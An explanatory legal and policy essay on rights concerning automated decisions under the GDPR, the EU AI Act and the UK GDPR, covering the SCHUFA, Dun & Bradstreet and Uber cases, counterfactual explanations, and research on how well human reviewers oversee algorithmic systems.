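Under the GDPR, all four rights depend on Article 22, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation that makes such decisions must tell people so (Articles 13 and 14) and explain the logic if they ask (Article 15). Article 22 allows these decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, but the person must normally still be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

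Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation even when an AI system only supports a decision. If an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk Annex III system for a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article gives no right to a human decision or to contest the outcome. It may have little effect before December 2027, when the Act's high-risk rules start to apply to these systems.

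The UK has moved away from the EU's general prohibition, though it still restricts decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has instead required safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Samiul Huq points out that these safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influences the outcome.

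| Right | EU GDPR | EU AI Act | UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 26 | Article 22C |
| Explanation | Article 15 | Article 86 | Article 15; Article 22C adds information about the decision |
| Human decision | Article 22: prohibition with exceptions | No individual right | Article 22C: human intervention |
| Contestation | Article 22 | No right to contest the decision itself | Article 22C |

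EU countries can pass laws that restrict the GDPR rights for purposes that include social security, if the restrictions are necessary and proportionate. A law on benefit fraud might therefore allow the agency to keep the worker's score from her, at least during an investigation.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, a trade-press report, the new version would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also let them do so even if a human could make the decision. At present, a customer can argue that a lender doesn't need to automate its decisions because its staff could make them, and this change would defeat that argument.

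The Council, which represents national governments, seems to have resisted the change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, found that an early Council text appeared to drop the change. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and that the European Parliament should settle its own in February. Article 22 therefore still applies unchanged, but the Commission's version could return when the Council and Parliament negotiate.

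### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts whether people will repay a loan from how others with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender turned down a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

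This answer would have left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had made no decision, and the lender that made the decision generally would not know how the score was calculated. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22.

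In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A data protection authority can therefore act against an unlawful system without waiting for the people affected to object.

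MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the German court still had to establish whether the score had determined the lender's decision to refuse OQ and, if so, whether an exception allowed the scoring. The CJEU did not say how much influence a score must have. A lender that rejects 98% of people with low scores clearly relies strongly on the scores, but the ruling does not settle whether one that rejects 60% does.

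The worker's score of 0.81 probably counts as a decision too, even though an investigator later decides whether her claim is false, because the score delays her payments before anyone looks at the file. The agency would therefore need a law authorising the automatic delay, and the CJEU said such a law must let people obtain human intervention, respond and challenge the decision. If an investigator read each file before delaying payment, Article 22 might not apply, unless the investigator almost always followed the score.

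### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU's leading case on explanations began in Austria when a phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not afford it. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed indicated that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

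An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a better explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough. CK challenged that decision, and a second court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check that the explanation was true, the expert also wanted the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers.

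In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. For a credit profile, it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the actual result differed from the score it had shown CK.

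A company must describe what it *actually* applied, so it cannot offer a plausible story written afterwards. This matters for language models because their written reasons can leave out a factor that changed the result. But the CJEU did not say how a company should explain a model that its own developers cannot understand. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, warns that explanations of such models may be expensive to produce and still only approximate.

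The blog also cites research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, in which people who received more information about how an algorithm worked made worse judgements on average. That is a reason to give CK a short explanation, but not to withhold the technical details from an expert who could check the explanation for her.

The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores that the expert wanted. An independent body could therefore examine Dun & Bradstreet's formula even if CK never saw it. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the judges who upheld Eric Loomis's sentence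 never learned how COMPAS weighed its factors.

An authority still needs the technical skill to examine what it receives, and Data Protection Report doubts that every authority will have it. An authority without that skill could appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) adds that companies don't know how authorities will keep their secrets safe. It also reports that a national court has asked the CJEU to interpret Article 86 of the AI Act, so the CJEU may eventually decide whether explanations under that article must meet a similar standard.

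### Two true explanations for one refusal

The CJEU's suggestion about different data resembles counterfactual explanations, a method that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result, such as "had your income been higher, you would have been accepted". Software tries different inputs to find data that are as close as possible to the person's real data but lead to the other outcome.

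Suppose a lender scores applicants by subtracting twice their debts from their income, both in thousands of euros. It subtracts another 6 if the applicant lives in a certain district, and accepts anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant from that district with an income of €36,000 and debts of €8,000 scores 36 − 16 − 6 = 14, so the lender rejects them.

The lender could truthfully say, "Had your income been €42,000, you would have been accepted", because 42 − 16 − 6 = 20. It could also truthfully say, "Had your debts been €5,000, you would have been accepted", because 36 − 10 − 6 = 20. Which change is smaller depends on how the lender measures it. The change in debt is smaller in euros (€3,000 against €6,000), but the change in income is smaller as a percentage (about 17% against 38%).

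The lender would also have accepted the applicant at another address. That explanation is the most likely to lead to a discrimination complaint, so the lender has a reason to send a different one. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several counterfactuals, which helps if the lender cannot leave out those likely to prompt complaints. A better safeguard would be to let applicants name a factor and ask whether changing it would have changed the result. The CJEU's reasoning could support such a request, since the explanation is meant to help people contest the decision, although the court did not go that far.

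Counterfactuals are most useful to applicants who want to know how to get accepted next time, and only if the lender keeps the same model. If the lender retrains the model before an applicant has paid off €3,000 of debt, it may still refuse the new application. An applicant who instead wants to contest the refusal needs to know whether the recorded debts are correct and whether the lender may lawfully use the address.

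### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. The case began in 2020, when the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French authority, CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, such as making detours to increase the fare, and deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found that no human intervened in either kind of case, including permanent deactivations, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

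Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber called the fine disproportionate. Uber said its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said few drivers were affected, since it deactivated 126 in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it is weak evidence of the total.

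The dispute over permanent deactivations is about facts, and Uber's records of who reviewed each case should help settle it. For temporary suspensions, the courts may have to decide how much income a driver must lose before the effect is significant. A few hours offline might not be enough, but a week without fares probably would be.

The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported in October 2026 that Uber had stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court had given a final ruling. The fine may well be reduced or annulled. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled in court or were still being challenged.

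None of the money goes to the drivers. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

The Dutch authority objected to the absence of a human, but some legal scholars doubt that people need a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq considered whether humans are more accurate, whether people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, whether machines fail to treat people as individuals, and whether automation harms others in society. He concluded that none of these concerns justifies a general right.

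Much of this argument depends on comparing machines with real officials. Like machines, officials generalise from past cases, make mistakes and give poor reasons. An agency can add a hearing to an automated procedure without handing the whole decision to a person. Instead of a right to a human decision, Aziz Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also takes account of due process, privacy and equality.

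In the narrow statistical sense, a model is calibrated if its scores match how often the predicted event happens. Of every 1,000 claims that a calibrated fraud model scores at 0.81, about 810 are false and 190 are honest. A court could test the model's calibration on closed files. But the worker may be one of the 190, and better calibration would not help her prove that her claim is honest.

A defender of Aziz Huq's view could reply that investigators without the model would wrongly suspect even more people. If so, that is a good reason to use the model to select files, but not to deny the worker a person who will look at her payslip, because the payslip contains information the model never had.

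Other writers think people lose something when a machine decides about them, even if it makes fewer mistakes. A French law of 1978 barred courts from judging a person's behaviour on the basis of an automated profile. In *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017), Meg Leta Jones connects such European rules to the idea that automated judgement offends human dignity by treating people as objects. On this view, someone who takes away a person's income should be able to understand what losing it means for that person.

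In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a related argument about equality, that in a democracy those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. Unlike the software, an official who stops the worker's benefit could one day lose a job and apply for the same benefit.

These arguments are persuasive for decisions that call for judgement, such as whether a claimant had a good excuse for missing an appointment. They are weaker where the law leaves nothing to judge. If everyone agrees that the worker paid contributions in only eleven months, an official who sympathises with her must still refuse. A human decision also does not guarantee respect, since an official can turn someone down after glancing at the file for twenty seconds. Hardly anyone would insist on waiting for a human to approve a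 claim that software could pay today.

The case for a right to human review of serious adverse decisions is therefore stronger than the case for a ban on automating them. Such a right need not be very expensive. Suppose software decides 100,000 claims and refuses 20,000. If a tenth of the people refused ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the agency needs 1,000 hours of staff time, less than one full-time job for a year. If all 20,000 asked, it would need about six full-time staff.

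A right that people have to invoke mainly helps those who know about it. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority that found nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention. An agency could instead review every refusal without waiting for a request, though this would cost more.

### Whether individual rights can reveal patterns

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) against relying too heavily on a right to explanation, partly because most people lack the time and expertise to use it. Another objection is that individual rights cannot reveal patterns across thousands of decisions, since each person sees only their own.

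The objection holds for explanations sent to one person at a time. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims with discrepancies, none of the 600 foreign-born claimants under investigation would learn from their letters that foreign-born claimants were six times as likely as others to be investigated.

People can also combine the data they receive. If a claimants' group collected the files of everyone under investigation, it would find that 60% were foreign-born. To tell whether that was unusual, the group would also need to know that foreign-born people made 20% of all claims, which nobody could learn by requesting their own data. In practice, the group would probably have files from only a few dozen volunteers. If it worked mainly with migrants, most of those volunteers would be foreign-born even if the agency had chosen files to investigate at random.

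The Uber case suggests how individual rights can still contribute to oversight. Drivers asked for their own data, a human rights group combined their complaints, and an authority with the legal power to demand information from Uber investigated its practice across several years. The drivers' requests helped to start the case, but only the authority could establish the whole pattern. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which found that the Commission's proposed GDPR changes would weaken employees' data rights. If employees found it harder to get their data, authorities could get fewer early warnings of this kind.

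The *Dun & Bradstreet* procedure could also uncover evidence that goes beyond the individual case. A court that obtained a year of scores to check one customer's explanation could also check them for bias against women or people from certain districts. But it would have no particular reason to do so unless someone raised the issue, and the customer might not raise it if she only wants her phone contract.

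Even a successful challenge may correct only one decision. If the worker proves that her employer failed to report a month of sick leave, the agency has to correct her record, but it may leave the same gap in her colleagues' records. A legislature could require the agency to search for similar cases whenever a challenge exposes an error that probably affects others.

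## What makes oversight meaningful

A right to human review helps the warehouse worker only if the reviewer can correct a mistake. Uber and the Dutch authority disagree about whether anyone reviewed the drivers' cases, but even a signature on every file would not prove that the reviews were good. Laws and guidelines therefore call for "meaningful" or "effective" oversight, usually without defining either word.

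### Transparency, accountability and control

Oversight overlaps with transparency, which gives people information about a system; accountability, which obliges someone to explain and justify their conduct; and control, which is the power to determine what the system does. An agency that publishes its fraud model's error rate is transparent even if nobody acts on the figure. A programmer who sets the model's threshold has control, but may never check what happens to the people who score above it.

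Holding reviewers accountable without giving them control can be worse than nothing. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of control" when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no means to do it. If something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame for faults in the system's design.

### Four conditions for a reviewer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the aim of reducing risk and derive four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

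The first is causal power, which means that the reviewer can change the system's output or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection form that nobody reads. A costly option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one.

The reviewer also needs to know enough about the situation to notice a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Sterz and colleagues call this epistemic access and stress that it does not require perfect knowledge. The reviewer also needs self-control, which is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can work so dull that the reviewer's mind wanders.

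Finally, reviewers need fitting intentions, meaning that they must want to reduce the risk. Prejudice and ordinary working conditions can both undermine this. A recruiter who must both hire the best candidates and check the software for unfairness may find that the two duties conflict. Reviewers who have to write a report every time they overrule the system may stop overruling it.

On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. The agency therefore shouldn't blame a caseworker for missing an error if it gave her no way to find or correct it. Sterz and colleagues treat all four conditions as matters of degree and leave open how much of each is enough.

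Causal power also comes in different kinds. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model the software as a program that can pause and ask a human a question. If the human can only stop the program or let it finish, they call the arrangement "trivial monitoring". If the program asks one question and the human's answer becomes the result, they call it "endpoint action". If the program can ask repeatedly and use the answers in further calculations, they call it "involved interaction". If a caseworker can stop a refusal but cannot approve the claim, the worker gets no money either way.

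Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction but argue that it has a drawback, since more human input makes the process harder to predict and therefore harder to explain. It doesn't seem to me that a process must be harder to explain because it is harder to predict. If chess players write down their moves, people can follow the game afterwards even though nobody could have predicted it.

### Defining oversight by its results

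Sterz and colleagues use "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes the two terms in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. It defines effective oversight as having a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness.

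These definitions overlap, because better decisions are themselves a result. It is more useful to call oversight meaningful when the reviewer has the knowledge, authority, time and motive to improve outcomes, and effective when outcomes improve. An agency can check whether oversight is meaningful before it switches a system on, but it needs test results or experience to establish whether oversight is effective.

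In the working definition by Gaube and colleagues, oversight is a deliberate activity in which designated people monitor a system and intervene, and its effectiveness depends on how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, error detection, and synergy, in which person and system together do better than either would alone.

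Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong and a caseworker deciding alone would get 80 wrong. Working with the system, she corrects 30 of its 50 errors but also overturns 40 correct decisions, so the total rises to 60. If she had overturned only 10 correct decisions, the total would have been 30, fewer than either would make alone. The severity of the errors also matters. If the 30 corrected errors were wrongful refusals and the 40 new ones were small overpayments, claimants might still be better off with 60 errors than with 50.

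Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, a caseworker corrects a single output before it does harm. In the systemic layer, an engineer looks for trends across cases and may retrain the model. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces laws and contracts, for instance by ordering retraining. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight because it can prevent harm to the person concerned, although someone who sees one file at a time can easily miss a trend.

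### First-degree and second-degree oversight

The legal scholar Johann Laux classifies overseers by whether they can influence the initial decision. First-degree overseers can, while second-degree overseers can only correct it afterwards. An investigator who reads the worker's file before the agency decides whether to delay her payment is a first-degree overseer. If the investigator does the same check after the payment has been delayed, that is second-degree oversight, and the worker may already have missed her rent.

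The programmer who chose the threshold also influenced the initial decision, without seeing the file. Laux would decide case by case whether developers have oversight duties. The argument for such duties is strongest when a system keeps changing, because the deployer may not be able to oversee it alone.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) uses a narrower concept of oversight, in which an overseer stands outside the main decision process and steps in when necessary. A caseworker who signs every refusal would be part of the decision, not its overseer. One reason for this view is that a person in the loop can merely rubber-stamp the results, whereas an outside supervisor with real power may protect people better. Separating the roles would also avoid the recruiter's conflict of duties. But this definition would exclude the arrangement many agencies rely on, and the AI Act's oversight article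 expressly covers systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers.

### What Article 14 requires

From December 2027, Article 14 will require providers of high-risk systems such as benefits software to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, the system must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

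- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, an extra rule requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, although a false match could do great harm in all of these areas.

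The list covers causal power and knowledge fairly well, but intentions hardly at all. Sterz and colleagues also point out that it includes the system's output but not its input. The worker's problem is an input error: a month is missing from her record, and a caseworker could interpret the refusal perfectly without noticing the gap.

Article 14 does not define "effectively" and sets no minimum time per case or share of errors that reviewers must catch. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* includes a more basic question for providers, which is who is responsible for oversight. The developer and the recruiter are both possible answers.

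Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard on human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and took comments until 7 October. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, but courts can still find its oversight measures ineffective.

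An agency cannot avoid Article 14 by having a caseworker sign each decision. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude from the SCHUFA ruling that complying with Article 14 does not guarantee that a decision falls outside the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions.

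### Who has to deal with automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize Article 14 for making providers responsible for awareness of automation bias, although deployers control many of its causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many files each caseworker gets, how much training they receive, and whether they answer for the results. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias.

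Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet its duty to make overseers aware of automation bias just by putting a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also argue that deployers should share this duty as far as they control the causes of the bias. Their reading is sensible, but awareness is still an odd target, because halving a caseworker's workload could reduce automation bias without making her any more aware of it.

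The duty would also be hard to enforce. One wrongly approved output does not prove automation bias, since the caseworker may have thought carefully and still made a mistake. On questions such as fairness in hiring, people may not agree on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the conditions of review, including the time stamps on decisions. They also want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases such as unwarranted distrust of algorithms.

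*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. If the benefits agent has already emailed a refusal to the worker, stopping the agent will not retract the email. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight must also take place before an agent acts. For example, the agency could let the agent draft refusals without giving it access to email.

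### Three reviewers who fall short

Imagine that the benefits agency has three people checking its system. A clerk has 30 seconds for each file, an expert can study any file but cannot overrule the system, and a manager can switch the system off but sees only monthly totals.

| Reviewer | Causal power | Knowledge | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Yes, over single files | No | Doubtful | Depends on targets |
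| Expert | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager | Yes, over the system | Overall trends only | Yes | Depends on targets |

The clerk gets through 840 files in a seven-hour day, or one every thirty seconds. That is long enough to read a score, but not to open the employer's letter and compare it with the contribution record, so the clerk fails the knowledge condition. Self-control is also doubtful, because few people could stay attentive through 840 similar files. More training would hardly help. If overruling the system requires five minutes of paperwork, each override takes as long as ten files, and a clerk with a daily target has a reason to avoid it. The EDPS describes a similar incentive in Australia's Robodebt scheme, where performance targets rewarded staff for issuing debt notices quickly instead of accurately.

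The expert meets every condition except causal power. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The benefits agency could give its expert influence without letting her decide cases. For example, her objection could suspend a refusal until a senior official answers it in writing.

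The manager has plenty of power but not enough knowledge to use it well. The monthly totals might show a sudden jump in refusals, so the manager meets the knowledge condition for that risk. But the totals would not show the 1,500 new errors in the benefits update.

If the clerk could send doubtful files to the expert, and the manager had to respond to the expert's findings, the agency might meet conditions that none of the three meets alone. But sharing the work can lead each person to assume that someone else will act. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

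### Inner workings or error patterns

All three reviewers would have the same problems with a scorecard that anyone could understand. Opacity is a separate obstacle only if the knowledge condition requires reviewers to understand how the model works internally.

One argument for models that people can read is that reviewers sometimes cannot judge an output independently. The EDPS sees clear advantages in such models for credit scoring and job performance, where this problem arises. The worker's fraud score is another such case. Someone who can read the rules may also spot a fault before it harms anyone, whereas an error pattern becomes visible only after the system has made the errors.

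On the opposing view, reviewers need to know when a system goes wrong but not why. Article 14 requires an understanding of "relevant capacities and limitations", which is much less than understanding the full mechanism. The EDPS itself warns that explanations of routine decisions may not reveal how a model handles unusual cases and can create false confidence. It recommends training reviewers on examples of the system's failures.

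Suppose reviewers know that the updated benefits system gets 19% of sick-leave claims wrong. They can check every sick-leave claim against payslips without knowing anything about the model's parameters. But they need the payslips and the time to read them, because they can't identify the wrong claims from the error rate alone. They also can't rely on that rate after the next update, because the new version may fail on a different group.

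Knowing a system's error patterns seems to be enough for meaningful oversight when a reviewer can check its decisions against independent evidence, provided someone keeps that knowledge up to date. Meaningful oversight therefore does not always require understanding the model's inner workings. The fraud score is an exception, because no independent evidence exists until someone investigates.

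## Whether human reviewers catch errors

Laws that require a human reviewer usually assume that someone with the power to overrule a system will notice when it is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) compared that assumption with research on how people use automated advice and concluded that it is mostly false.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

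Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials must keep their discretion. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal system is likely to have a high impact. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

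Green first argues that people cannot do what these policies require. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output. Discretion helps only if officials use it well, and Green cites evidence that they often don't. London police who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whom the tool had recommended for release.

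The second criticism is that requiring oversight makes faulty systems seem acceptable. The Wisconsin court that upheld Eric Loomis's sentence worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, but allowed judges to use it because they could exercise discretion. Green replies that there was little evidence that a judge's oversight would make an unreliable tool reliable enough to use. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but much weaker evidence that the human reduces the risk.

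The second criticism depends largely on the first, because people would be right to feel reassured if reviewers did catch most errors.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a system decides 10,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. A reviewer checks every case and corrects 80 of the errors (40%). She also wrongly overturns only 5% of the 9,800 correct decisions, but this creates 490 new errors. The total rises to 200 − 80 + 490 = 610, about three times as many errors as before the review.

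In general, review removes a share of cases equal to the error rate times the catch rate, and adds a share equal to the rate of correct decisions times the false-override rate. It reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × false-override rate.

In the example, the left side is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 and the right side is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. To break even, the reviewer could wrongly overturn only about 0.8% of the correct decisions. The condition holds when more than half of her overrides are right, but here only 80 of 570 (14%) are.

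The same reviewer would reduce the number of errors if the system were less accurate. If its error rate were 20%, she would correct 800 of 2,000 errors and add 400, leaving 1,600. She corrects more errors than she adds only when the system's error rate is above about 11%. As a system becomes more accurate, its reviewers therefore have to be more careful about overruling it to avoid making the results worse.

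Since some errors do more harm than others, the review could still be worthwhile, but only if a correction prevented more than about six times the harm a new error caused (490 ÷ 80). An agency could aim for this by letting reviewers overturn refusals but not approvals.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can make reviewers catch fewer errors. They may follow a wrong suggestion, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

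In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a standard category for how suspicious it looked. They saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

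| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The effect may be larger or smaller in a hospital. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, Sánchez (2026) notes that the system was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

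Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This is particularly worrying for the benefits agency, because a caseworker may not look for a missing month of contributions if the system has not flagged it.

Experience seems to keep some specialists from being misled by AI errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine doctors' readings of 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced doctors rated 63.3% of readings as unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. For very experienced doctors, the share was 63.3% both times. Each group made only 30 such readings, so the result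 is encouraging but tentative.

In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so the problem may not be specific to machines.

### Misusing good advice

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, studied how well people use risk scores. They recruited 1,156 people online to estimate how likely defendants were to be arrested or miss court before trial, and 732 to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. Each participant judged 40 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. Some participants saw no risk score, and the rest saw a score in one of five formats.

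The researchers graded each estimate as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a prediction of 50% always gets 0.75. In the court cases, participants averaged 0.768 across all six conditions, while the risk score alone got 0.803. Most formats that included the risk score made people more accurate than they were without it, but under no condition could they reliably judge the accuracy of the risk score or of their own predictions. A reviewer who can't judge these has little basis for deciding when to override the risk score.

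People may also apply a score unevenly. *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) describes an experiment in which people estimated defendants' risk after seeing a score. When the score was higher than the estimate they would otherwise have made, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white defendants. A developer who checks only the model for bias would miss this effect.

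A score can even change reviewers' priorities. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 people to make decisions as well as predictions. Seeing a score made their predictions more accurate, but it also made them give more weight to risk when making decisions. They approved 8.3% less government aid for home improvements, and the racial gap in pretrial detention grew by 1.9%. In a real agency, this would change policy without a vote by the legislature.

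The participants in all these experiments were members of the public, and officials might do better. A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no AI. Another got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

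The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women when they used the discriminatory one. Yet even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more in the experiment by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

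One reason for caution is that participants had a financial incentive to follow the generic AI. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and the generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one. But recruiters and loan officers have similar incentives at work, and in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

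### Combining a person with a more accurate system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI systems and the two together did on the same task. To compare different tasks, it divided each difference in performance by its standard deviation. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

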